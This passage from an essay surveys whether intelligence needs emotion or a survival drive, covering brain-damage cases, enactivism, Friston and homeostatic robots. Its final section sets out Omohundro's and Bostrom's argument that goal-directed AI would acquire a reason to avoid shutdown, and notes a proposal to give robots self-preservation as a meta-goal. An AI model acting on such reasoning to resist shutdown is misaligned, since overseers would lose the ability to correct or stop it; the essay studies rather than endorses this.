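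Later measurements of sweating have not supported the hypothesis. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013), Fernie and Tunney questioned players after every ten cards and recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) reports that their players did well and that most had partial knowledge from about the twentieth card. Yet the players did not sweat more before drawing from a bad deck than from a good one at any stage. The 2023 study, in which the odds changed during the game, also failed to find the predicted signals in several tests. It is cautious about calling the hypothesis false, since a failed prediction can also mean that something was wrong with the measurement.

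*Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, concludes that conscious thought may guide players more than researchers first believed, although players' knowledge and choices may depend on partly separate mechanisms. The task has been a standard clinical test of decision-making since 2007, covering 13 psychiatric and neurological conditions, according to Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*.

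The theory about bodily signals is in doubt, but few people doubt that someone can keep an average or high IQ after frontal lobe damage and still make ruinous decisions. It is uncertain whether the loss of feeling causes the bad decisions, because the damage might cause each separately.

### People who start almost nothing unprompted

Damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help start and select actions, can cause athymhormia, also called loss of psychic self-activation. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 64-year-old retired police officer who became almost completely inactive within a few weeks. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he had always disliked as contentedly as his favourites. He said he was not sad or anxious and had no thoughts in his mind.

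Habib's other main case was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes on both sides of the brain, he did things only because he felt he ought to. "I have no appetite, no need for eating; I only eat by principle," he said. He would sit in silence opposite his neurologist until the first question, then answer briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what had been on his mind during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He stayed like this for at least seven years, with intact memory and high intellectual functioning.

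Self-protection can fail in such people even when they understand the danger. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who stopped swimming and sank to the bottom of his pool. He realised he was drowning and knew a few kicks would bring him to the surface, but he didn't feel like kicking. He swam up only when his daughter dived in after him. He turned out to have two large brain tumours, one of which was pressing on his basal ganglia. The article also reports that a young woman with the condition sat on a beach for hours after the shade had moved away, even though she felt the heat, and suffered second-degree burns.

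It isn't clear that these people have lost their affects. According to Scientific American, they feel hunger and pain but lack the will to respond, whereas both of Habib's patients had lost their appetite. *Disconnecting force from money* suggests that the fault can lie in the link between affect and action. Thirteen patients squeezed a handgrip, sometimes as hard as the experimenter told them to and sometimes to win money, with a harder squeeze winning more. They followed instructions as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease did. Their skin responded to the sums on offer just as much, so their bodies seemed to register the value of the money, but they did not squeeze harder when more was at stake.

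*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man with a normal IQ who lost his job after a stroke and then did not bother to claim unemployment benefit. In one test he watched a traffic light and earned money by moving his eyes to a target as soon as possible after it turned green. The reward shrank with every fraction of a second, and moving too early cost ten pence. Since an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare, earning well meant gambling on when the light would change. Healthy people gambled on 42 per cent of trials and KD on 8 per cent. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, he began to gamble more, and by the end of the session he did so on 43 per cent of trials. A related drug later made him more motivated and sociable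 in daily life. Levodopa is unlikely to have given him new knowledge in an hour, so he must already have had most of what the task required.

Two recoveries add to the evidence that drive and thinking are separate capacities. Habib describes a travelling salesman whose memory and abstract reasoning recovered within a year of a stroke in the thalamus, a relay station connected to the basal ganglia, but whose inertia remained. The reverse happened to LD, a kitchen aide who suffered brain damage after a heroin overdose. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) report in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* that his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent between 15 and 36 months after the overdose. He went shopping and chose films again, but his planning and memory stayed poor. Neither case is clear-cut. LD, for example, had widespread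 damage, and his disordered movements may have hidden some of his recovery.

These patients can reach many of the goals that other people give them, so whether they have intelligence without drive or intelligence they can't use depends partly on who sets the goal. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reports normal intellectual capacities in three such patients, whose mental inertia lifted when somebody stimulated them. But the examiner has to keep urging them on, and so in effect supplies their drive during the test. If intelligence is an ability, the professor still had it while he sat in silence, even though he wasn't using it.

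One test result does not fit this answer. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the examiner says only "right" or "wrong", and the person must work out whether to sort the cards by colour, shape or number. The professor had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. The test comes closer than most to finding something out for oneself, and acquiring knowledge is half of what intelligence means. He may have failed because being right no longer mattered to him, or because his strokes had disrupted the circuits that the frontal lobes work through.

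Athymhormia supports the premise that intelligence supplies no goals of its own. The professor's fine intellect did not give him anything to want, although his eating "by principle" shows that old habit or a sense of duty could still make him eat. His case is much weaker evidence about the survival drive in particular. He lost interest in his work and his garden as well as his food, so we can't say which of these losses emptied his mind. He had also learned to think before he lost these interests, over a lifetime of caring strongly about things.

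### Interrupting, ranking and stopping

Another argument rests on how a mind must be designed rather than on evidence from patients. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that any mind with several goals and limited time in a changing world needs some of the functions that emotions serve in people. He was replying to a psychologist who thought that machines could not think like people because they had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time.

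Simon thought that a mind that works on one thing at a time needs a way to interrupt itself when something urgent happens, and he identified emotion with this. If a woman is doing her tax return on the day it is due and smoke comes from the oven, something must break into her calculations. She must put the fire before the tax return, and the tax return before her unread messages. Simon thought such a mind also needs rules for stopping, such as accepting the first result that is good enough or giving up after too many failures. Without such a rule, the woman could keep hunting for receipts, because another one might always turn up.

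Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981) that a robot with many motives would need ways to compare them and to let urgent ones interrupt the rest. These mechanisms would sometimes produce states like anxiety, in which a concern keeps interrupting the robot when it tries to attend to something else. Emotion would therefore be a by-product of these mechanisms, and engineers would not have to build it in separately.

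The philosopher Ronald de Sousa connected emotion with the frame problem, which is the difficulty of knowing what to ignore. In a fable by Daniel Dennett, a robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It starts to deduce the consequences of pulling the battery out on its wagon, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that this won't change the colour of the walls. Telling the robot to ignore irrelevant facts does not help, because it then has to work through them all to find out which are irrelevant. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), de Sousa suggested that emotions solve this problem for us by making a few things stand out before reasoning starts, as when a frightened person looks for the door.

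Damasio describes asking a patient with ventromedial damage to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The patient took out his diary and spent almost half an hour going through the reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he agreed. The patient could come up with plenty of reasons but had no sense that the choice was not worth half an hour.

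Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that a machine could be intelligent without emotions. He saw each emotion as a way of thinking that switches some mental resources on and others off, as anger makes people quicker and less careful. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues in *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?* (2017) that they do, and that engineers should not add emotion as a separate part, because it is so closely interwoven with cognition in the brain. That interweaving is well established, but researchers dispute whether intelligence requires it or evolution just happened to build our brains that way, and they can't settle this from anatomy.

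The physicist Claudius Gros separates emotion from survival in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009). He defines the survival instinct as the task of keeping certain variables, such as blood sugar or a robot's battery charge, within a set range. In his proposal, emotional control is a second layer that works through chemicals like dopamine, which change how whole regions of the brain respond and learn. Each kind of emotional control has a preferred level of activity. A system that received too little input would become "bored" and learn to avoid such situations, while one that received too much would become "stressed".

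Gros argues that a mind concerned only with survival would waste its opportunities when it was safe, because it would have no reason to explore. He therefore doubts that logic and a survival instinct could produce human-level intelligence without emotions. But he describes emotional control as generally independent of the need to survive. If he is right, the design argument supports curiosity and boredom at least as strongly as it supports fear. His evidence is thin. He admits that his central hypothesis, which links rewards to these preferred levels, had no direct clinical support. He infers the need for emotions largely from the fact that evolution used them and nobody had found another way.

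The design argument is persuasive about functions, but it doesn't show that an interruption must be felt. An ordinary computer interrupts one task when a key is pressed, ranks waiting tasks, and abandons a search after a set time. A defender of emotion could rightly answer that these rules work because programmers decided in advance what was urgent, and that a mind in an unpredictable world would have to judge this for itself. But judging urgency means giving some things more weight than others, which unfelt states could do, as in the case of the deer.

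### From valuation to survival

The patients and the design argument both involve valuation, the ranking of some outcomes above others. A mind plausibly needs this to choose well. Concluding that it also needs a drive to survive requires assuming that the ranking must put staying alive at or near the top, or at least depend on it.

Damasio's theory gives a reason to assume this. The markers come from the system that regulates the body, and that system exists to keep the body alive. On this view, the woman avoids the dishonest builder with machinery that her ancestors used to avoid rotten meat. But the origin of the machinery does not determine what a person or animal values now. A dying man may decide with great care and feeling which of his children should have the house, although he will not live to see the result. The male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs during mating,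 because selection shaped its nervous system to put mating above its own life.

A chess program can assign values without any concern for survival. A simple one counts a pawn as one point, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Suppose it can capture a rook but would lose its queen on the next move. The exchange is worth 5 – 9 = –4, so the program chooses a quiet move worth 0. It repeats this comparison for the replies to each move and the replies to those. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, three moves by each side can go in 35⁶, or roughly 1.8 billion, different ways, so the program also has to drop unpromising lines and stop searching before its time runs out. It does all this without bodily signals. It will sacrifice its queen to win, and its scores include no penalty for being switched off halfway through the game.

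Gros, by contrast, calls the program's chance of winning its one "survival variable", which would make every careful move an act of self-preservation. This stretches the word "survival" too far, because the program is undamaged after a defeat and can start another game at once. If any quantity that a system acts to keep high or steady counts as its survival, then a thermostat preserves itself whenever it corrects a room's temperature, and the claim that intelligence needs a survival drive means only that intelligence needs a goal.

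Still, a program that plays only chess lacks intelligence in the sense of reaching goals in many kinds of situation. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, try to extend the point to general intelligence. They argue that an agent would satisfy five established definitions of intelligence if it had motivation, could predict what comes next, understood cause and effect, and learned from experience. They define motivation as a ranking of states as better or worse for a given goal, together with a push towards the better ones. The ranking must be grounded, meaning tied to something outside the agent's own symbols, such as the result of a game or a person's approval. They argue that none of this requires a living body.

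They challenge Damasio's view. An animal needs intelligence, they argue, because keeping its inner conditions within the range that life requires is hard in a changing world. They call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" and say another equally difficult goal could demand as much intelligence. Their example is a language model with a memory and internet access, whose human partner asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model could sell corrections to computer code, compare what each kind of work earned, and do more of whatever paid best. The partner carries out the model's instructions but contributes no ideas.

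This agent resembles Habib's professor, who could work on a problem once somebody had given it to him. Ma and Narayanan would not regard that as a defect, because they count caring and setting new goals as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence as such. An uncaring algorithm that does only what it is told could therefore qualify. Readers who think an intelligent being must find some of its own goals will disagree, partly over what "intelligence" means. But even they would be asking for curiosity or ambition, which the agent could have without wanting to go on existing.

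Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment makes things easier for the agent by assuming that computing power and energy are so plentiful that they cost almost nothing. The agent never has to pay for its own electricity, so the question of looking after itself doesn't come up. This doesn't weaken their reply to Damasio, because an agent that did have to pay could treat electricity as a business expense. It would then protect its power supply in order to keep making money, as a courier looks after her bicycle in order to keep making deliveries.

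A more radical objection is that the chess program and the money-making agent do not value anything. Their scores matter to the people who use them, but winning is neither good nor bad for the programs themselves. Damasio's later work on homeostasis and machines moves toward this view. The objection assumes that nothing can matter to a being that has nothing to lose. It no longer relies on how people with brain damage behave, since a program can choose well whether or not its choices matter to it.

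## Whether a mind must have its own survival at stake

Some philosophers and biologists hold that a being can have a mind only if it has something to lose, because otherwise nothing could matter to it. If they are right, anything without a stake in its own survival is not intelligent, even if it plays chess well.

### From Spinoza to metabolism

Baruch Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that each thing strives, as far as it can, to go on existing. He called this striving *conatus* and considered it the thing's essence. He reasoned that nothing contains the cause of its own destruction, so a thing perishes only when something external destroys it. He thought that even suicide must have external causes. But he applied the doctrine to everything that exists, including stones, so it doesn't explain why only some things, such as animals, flee from danger.

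Hans Jonas traced the difference between living and nonliving things to metabolism. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he pointed out that a stone continues to exist without doing anything because it keeps the same matter, while a mouse must constantly replace its matter by eating and breathing, or it dies. Jonas concluded that every organism is concerned about its own existence, because existing is something it has to keep doing. To call an organism "concerned" is to claim much more than the chemistry shows, and later writers have tried to justify that claim.

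### From making oneself to making sense

The modern argument begins with the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the idea of autopoiesis, or "self-making", in the early 1970s. A bacterium's enzymes help build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on working. Each part helps to produce the others. Varela later helped to found the enactive school, which builds a theory of mind on this idea:

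1. A living thing continually makes itself.
2. Its existence is precarious, because it falls apart if it stops.
3. So some things are good for it and others are bad.
4. So its surroundings have meaning for it.
5. Intelligence is the handling of such meaning, so a being with nothing at stake cannot be intelligent.

In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson illustrates the middle of the argument with bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar has the same chemical structure with or without bacteria, but it is food for them only because their metabolism can use it. Enactivists call this kind of relation to the world sense-making. Thompson sees it as the beginning of mind, and human thought as a much richer form of it.

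Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, noticed a gap before the third step. A cell either goes on producing itself or it doesn't. If the water around it slowly heats up, the cell is still producing itself one degree below the temperature that will kill it, just as it was when the water was comfortably warm. Self-production alone therefore doesn't make the hotter water worse for the cell. For that, the cell must be able to register that it is approaching a limit and respond. Di Paolo calls this ability adaptivity. *E. coli* has it, since it responds to poison before the poison starts to kill it. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such additions as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, or perhaps departures from it.

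Adaptivity brings the argument closer to a survival drive, since a cell without it could be in danger and have no inner state that responded to the danger. But engineers can copy adaptivity, as in a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger at 20 per cent battery, before it reaches its limit. Enactivists would answer that the robot does not make itself, so an empty battery is a problem for its owner and not for the robot. They need self-making to explain why the limit belongs to the organism, and adaptivity to explain how getting closer to it can matter.

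The theory's founders, Maturana and Varela, came to disagree about whether anything is good or bad for a cell. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach with Maturana's and examines whether scientists should describe living things in terms of purpose and value, which are usually out of place in science. Maturana thought that purposes exist only in an observer's description. Varela had agreed with him, but in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms have their own purposes. The philosopher Nathaniel Barrett objects that their paper leaves it unclear what value is, and that later work on adaptivity and agency has not clarified it.

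This objection seems right. Poison is bad for a bacterium in the sense that it stops the bacterium from making itself, much as rust is bad for a bridge because it stops the bridge from bearing loads. Unlike the bridge, the bacterium repairs itself, but we still need a reason to think that self-repair makes damage matter to the bacterium, as pain matters to a dog.

### Deciding what is relevant

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed recent attempt to connect self-making with intelligence. It starts from a wider version of the frame problem that the robot in Dennett's fable failed to solve. In the paper's terms, chess is a small world because its rules specify every legal move. A street is a large world because nobody can list in advance everything that might affect a pedestrian, so she has to pick out what is relevant before she can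 start solving a problem.

They argue that an algorithm cannot do this without help. To search for the relevant features, it needs limits on where to search, and finding those limits takes another search, which needs limits of its own. A programmer can stop the regress by setting limits in advance, but then the programmer has decided what is relevant.

On their account, organisms escape the regress because they have goals of their own. A shut door is an obstacle to someone who wants to leave and a help to someone who wants quiet. A being to which nothing is good or bad cannot tell which features of a situation matter. They also hold that a being can be truly motivated only if it can perish, or at least suffer strain or damage. Every organism therefore has at least one goal, to keep producing itself, which it can pursue without being aware of it.

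Jaeger and colleagues' own example of the bacterium makes the contrast with algorithms look less sharp. They attribute its ability to tell food from poison to trial and error over countless generations. A bacterium inherits receptors for some relevant chemicals because ancestors with those receptors survived, not because it worked out which chemicals were relevant. A neural network that has learned from millions of photographs to pick out pedestrians seems to be in a similar position. Jaeger and colleagues object that people have still set the network's frame indirectly. But natural selection set the bacterium's frame, so the bacterium didn't choose its own either.

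They could reply that organisms later change their frame, because an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it keep reshaping one another. This describes a crow better than it describes a bacterium. The reply also shifts the argument from mortality to flexibility, and a machine might be flexible without being mortal.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They accept that algorithms can imitate parts of what organisms do, but deny that algorithms can capture all of it. Yet a machine could cross a street without a complete theory of relevance, as long as it noticed the cars. In the subtitle of his earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger says that artificial agents are not, and never will be, proper agents. He may be right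 about agency, but an imitation that reached the same goals in as many kinds of situations would still be intelligent by most definitions.

### Seth and Friston

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects the mind with staying alive. In *Being a beast machine* (2018), he and Manos Tsakiris argue that the brain constantly predicts signals from the heart, gut and other organs to keep the body within safe limits. They think that emotions and the basic sense of being someone come from these predictions. Seth links consciousness to being alive, but he treats intelligence as separate and thinks machines could become highly intelligent without feeling anything. Even if his theory is true, it doesn't support the last step of the enactive argument.

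Karl Friston's free-energy principle is more general. Friston, also a neuroscientist, starts from the fact that living things stay within a small part of the range of states that are physically possible. A person's body temperature, for instance, stays close to 37 °C. In Friston's theory, the surprise of an observation is

surprise = –ln(probability of the observation).

The probability comes from a model of what normally happens to this kind of creature. If the model gives a temperature near 37 °C a probability of 0.9 and one near 34 °C a probability of 0.01, the first has a surprise of about 0.1 and the second about 4.6. The creature can't usually calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can work with a quantity that is never lower than surprise:

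free energy = surprise + error in its beliefs about the causes.

The error is zero when the creature's beliefs are the best it could draw from the evidence under its model, and positive otherwise. The creature can reduce free energy through perception, by improving its beliefs, or through action, by changing what it senses, as when someone who is getting cold puts on a coat.

"Surprise" has a special meaning here. A man lost in a blizzard has every reason to expect to freeze, so freezing would not surprise him in the ordinary sense. To explain why he looks for shelter, the model has to treat warmth as probable even when all the evidence points to cold. Its probabilities therefore represent what he needs as well as what he foresees.

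It is unclear whether "minimising free energy" describes a drive or only the fact that something persists. In its most general form, the principle applies to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings and within a limited range of states. A pebble does this for thousands of years with no inner state that moves it to do so. The general principle therefore has the same weakness as Spinoza's doctrine, since it covers stones as well as mice.

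Active inference, the part of the theory that deals with action, describes a creature that predicts what its actions would lead to and chooses the ones likely to produce the states it favours. If those states include being warm and fed, this amounts to a survival drive, whether or not the creature feels anything. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) presents active inference as a form of enactivism. Some enactivists reject this view. They object that the mathematics assumes a system that settles into a stable pattern, whereas an organism's way of living can change during its life, as a caterpillar's does.

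The equations in Friston's theory do not require the favoured states to have anything to do with survival. If a programmer made checkmate the probable outcome instead of a body temperature of 37 °C, the same equations would describe a machine that plays chess. The theory can describe how a creature that favours staying alive pursues survival, but it does not show that every mind must favour staying alive.

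### Machines with something to lose

Damasio accepts much of the enactive picture but thinks engineers could build it into machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal", which governs its other goals. A delivery robot with this meta-goal might put down its parcel because its motor was overheating.

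They suggest building such robots from soft materials, some of which can now detect and locate damage or repair themselves. Homeostasis would give the robot something like feelings, which would indicate how well it was doing, as hunger and pain do for an animal. They predict that this would make the robot work better in a wider range of environments. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists other things that a machine might regulate, including its battery charge and the congestion of its computing. These would have to be part of the system that controls the machine, and a written message that its battery is low would not be enough.

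The proposal answers whose goals the robot would be pursuing, but gives little reason to expect intelligent behaviour. A robot that cared above all about its own condition might do best to stay in the garage. People would still have to give it a reason to deliver parcels, perhaps by making its electricity depend on deliveries. It would then need intelligence to survive, as animals do, but only because delivering parcels in a city is difficult. A robot that cared only about parcels would face the same difficulty.

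### The experiment with changing labels

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a small part of the idea in a computer simulation. They gave a neural network pictures of handwritten digits to classify and, in a second series of tests, pictures of clothes. Such a network learns from examples by adjusting its connections, and its learning rate sets the size of the adjustments. Programmers often fix this rate, but in this experiment the digits 0 to 4 could lower it and the digits 5 to 9 could raise it, so what the network classified could change how well it learned.

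At regular intervals, for example after every 100 pictures, the program did the following:

1. The network classified the current picture, say as an 8.
2. The program worked out the new learning rate if the network "ingested" the digit. An 8 would raise it by a tenth of the starting rate.
3. It simulated two versions of the network learning from the most recent pictures, one at the current rate and one at the new rate.
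4. If the new rate led to more correct answers, the network ingested the digit and its learning rate changed. Otherwise it rejected the digit and kept the old rate.

The researchers then picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every 0 counted as a 9 and every 9 as a 0. The swap also reversed the two digits' effects on the learning rate. They compared the network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate changed at random, running each network 20 times.

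When the labels were stable, the network with the fixed learning rate did best, and the self-regulating network was slightly less accurate. The difference remained small up to about ten swaps in each pass through the training pictures. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 pictures, the fixed-rate network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. The self-regulating network also had the best average when calm periods alternated with periods of rapid change. But it tended to keep its learning rate high after a period of change ended, which may be why it did relatively poorly in the calm periods that followed.

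A simple calculation shows why a higher rate helps. Each swap involves two of the ten digits, so at the fastest pace a digit keeps its label for 500 pictures on average, and about 50 of those show that digit. A learner that moves 0.5 per cent of the remaining way to the right answer with each example covers only 22 per cent of the distance after 50 examples, while one that moves 5 per cent covers 92 per cent. These learners are much simpler than a neural network, but the principle is the same. Forgetting quickly helps when labels change quickly, but large adjustments mostly add noise when labels are stable.

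It is less clear that having something at stake made any difference. Man and colleagues write that accurate recognition is desirable to the network itself, because a network that misreads a digit may wrongly predict the digit's effect. In their pseudocode, however, a network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 and ingests it gets the increase that an 8 would have given, so the mistake does it no direct harm. The program keeps the learning rate suitable in the third step, by trying out both rates on recent pictures.

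To isolate the effect of vulnerability, the researchers would need another network that ran the same trials but could raise or lower its learning rate regardless of which digit it saw. If that network did as well, the benefit would come from adjusting the learning rate, not from depending on the digits. They also acknowledge that they did not compare their method with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, such as ADAM, and that they used only two fairly simple sets of images.

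The network could not die, either. If its learning rate was poor, it classified badly until the rate improved, but the program kept running. Man and colleagues describe the goal as "simply to keep playing the game", but the network's rule for choosing was to get more answers right. The experiment is good evidence that a system can benefit from regulating how fast it learns, but weak evidence that intelligence needs a concern for survival.

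In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never act again. Simulated agents usually aren't mortal in this sense. When one falls off a cliff, for example, the program puts it back at the start.

They argue that a mortal agent has to keep its options open. They measure options by "empowerment", which depends on how many different futures the agent can bring about. A robot that can reliably reach any of eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a broken wheel leaves only two places it can reach, it has 1 bit, and if it is dead it has none. To keep empowerment high for a long time, the robot would have to understand causes well enough to cope with new situations. It would also benefit from other agents' help, and might come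 to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself.

This is an interesting design for future experiments, but mortality may not be the part that produces general intelligence. A robot with a long and varied task would need to understand causes even if someone could always restart it. The account of care also has a weakness. A robot that looks after others because they widen its own options has little reason to look after a frail patient who can do nothing for it, yet care of the elderly is one of the article's intended uses.

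### Whether only the mortal can care

The enactive argument starts from living things and concludes that the world has meaning for them. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a precarious existence is enough for meaning. To rule out a mind with nothing at stake, enactivists also need to show that meaning has no other source. Ma and Narayanan object that we can't infer this from the fact that every intelligent being so far has been a living organism. All of those beings have also contained water, but that doesn't show that intelligence requires water.

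Suppose a woman could no longer die or be injured but still got headaches. The headaches would be bad for her although they did not threaten her existence or damage her body. Jaeger and colleagues might count a headache as a kind of strain. But if every unpleasant state counts as strain, they are claiming only that a being must be able to feel or register something as bad, which does not require its survival to be at stake. They could say instead that headaches exist only because her ancestors were mortal. That may be true, but it concerns where her aversion came from, not what she needs to have it now.

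Being alive doesn't guarantee that a creature cares about staying alive, either. Habib's professor had a body that made and repaired itself like anyone else's, yet he had no appetite and ate only on principle. Jaeger and colleagues propose that the most basic standard of right action for an organism is whatever keeps it alive. By that standard, the male redback spider acts wrongly when he somersaults onto the female's fangs. If we say that he acts rightly because he will father more young, we are judging him by reproduction instead of his own survival.

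A system can also avoid something that does not endanger it. In *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues grew cultures of 47 to 110 nerve cells from rat brains and stimulated some of the cells electrically. Earlier work had shown that larger cultures learn whatever response stops the stimulation. Masumori and colleagues found that when a culture could not stop it, the cells gradually responded less, as if ignoring it.

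Simulated networks behaved in the same way, though a simulation has no metabolism to protect. The behaviour follows from a rule that strengthens a connection between two cells when the first fires just before the second, and weakens it when the order is reversed. If the second cell's activity switches off the stimulation of the first, the connection between them gets stronger. The researchers regard this avoidance as a form of motivation, but at least in the simulated networks, it does not depend on anything being at stake.

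Bacteria raise a different problem for enactivists because they make themselves, regulate themselves well and can easily die, yet have little intelligence. This shows that self-maintenance is not enough for high intelligence. Enactivists can readily accept this, since they claim only that self-maintenance is the foundation, but they still have to explain what must be added. The likely candidates are memory, the ability to predict, and knowledge of causes, and none of these obviously requires a body that can die.

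Ma and Narayanan's suggestion that survival is one hard goal among others therefore seems more plausible for problem-solving. They concede on practical grounds that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in machines with bodies, because it is difficult to build a digital world as rich as the physical one. A body would give a machine more to learn from, whether or not the machine cared about losing it.

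### Performance and understanding

Enactivists can answer that a system can solve problems without understanding them. A pocket calculator gives the right answer to a sum about money without understanding what money is, while the person pressing the keys understands because she has rent to pay. On this view, calling a chess program intelligent credits it with the understanding of the people who built or use it.

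Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply this reply to language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of human writing to produce text. They hold that speaking a language requires a body, participation in life with others, and a precarious existence. Downes, a writer on education and technology, quotes their warning against mistaking impressive engineering for a mastery of language, and considers their article "really wrong", though in interesting ways. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs attribute the models' human-like text to patterns in the way people use language. If that is correct, a model's sentences about hunger get their meaning from people who have been hungry.

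The models' fluency is nevertheless a problem for enactivism. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out that such theories had long implied that a system without a living being's perspective could not become so competent with language. Enactivists must now accept either that language models make sense of the world without a living body or that such competence doesn't require sense-making.

Tom Froese, himself an enactivist, takes the first option. According to *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), he argues that the most advanced models engage in a non-biological form of sense-making, through a body that technology provides. This keeps the link between competence and sense-making but gives up the claim that sense-making requires metabolism. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* describes an attempt to keep more of the original theory by giving an artificial agent a body that steadily declines as it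 learns to use language with partners. The study distinguishes this engineered mortality from the self-production of organisms. Its simulated body is a single quantity that can only go down, which Maturana and Varela would not consider a living thing.

The second option keeps the theory of meaning intact but makes it irrelevant to what machines can do. If a machine with nothing at stake could hold a conversation, repair an engine and plan a journey as well as a person, it would have the abilities that most definitions of intelligence describe. An enactivist could still deny that it understood anything. The denial might be true, and it would matter for deciding whether we could wrong the machine by switching it off, but it would not change the machine's abilities.

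Enactivists could avoid this result by predicting that a machine without understanding would eventually fail where a living being would cope. Jaeger and colleagues come close to this when they write that algorithms cannot truly improvise. The argument from precariousness would then make a claim about performance. But enactivists would have to name a task that no machine without a stake in its own survival could learn, and the theory does not yet specify one.

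## Whether having goals gives a mind a reason to preserve itself

Even if a machine can be intelligent with nothing of its own at stake, it may have a reason to protect itself. Suppose its only goal is to keep a garden watered all summer. It cannot do that if someone switches it off in June. Its goal therefore gives it a reason to stay on, even though it did not evolve to flee predators and need not feel anything. This is the main objection to the view that a survival drive has to be an evolved emotion.

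### From a goal to a reason to survive

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, protect their goals from alteration and avoid harm. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, he reasoned from economics rather than psychology. For almost any goal, a system that breaks can make no further progress, so nobody has to program it to avoid harm.

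The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some instrumental goals, because a few things are useful for almost any purpose. For self-preservation, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal that reaches some way into the future.
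2. In many situations, it can do more for that goal later if it still exists.
3. So it has an instrumental reason to go on existing.
4. The more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to recognise this reason and act on it.
5. The first two steps are true of a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will try to preserve themselves.

Bostrom thinks that agents with no final interest in their own survival would still care about it "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions, though not all.

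An agent may have a reason to preserve itself and still not act on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several final goals, and that what helps one may harm another. The garden machine might also have the goal of doing as its owner asks. To predict that it will protect itself, we would have to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

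### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Bostrom combines this argument with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is only one part of intelligence, but it is the part that matters for the argument about survival.

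Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. To the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that some goals are foolish, Bostrom replies with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but he could still be superb at arranging for all his pains to fall on a Tuesday, and the thesis is only about that kind of ability.

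The thesis concerns what is possible. It doesn't tell us which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, or easy to build.

Bostrom agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence is a means to goals and not a source of them. All three also expect evolved creatures to want food, air and safety for their own sake, and think an artificial mind need not. They disagree about what such a mind would want as a means to something else.

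### What survival is worth to a coffee robot

Stuart Russell's example is a robot that someone has sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. If someone stops it and nothing takes its place, the probability falls to 0.1, since its owner might get up and make the coffee herself. The value of continuing is the difference:

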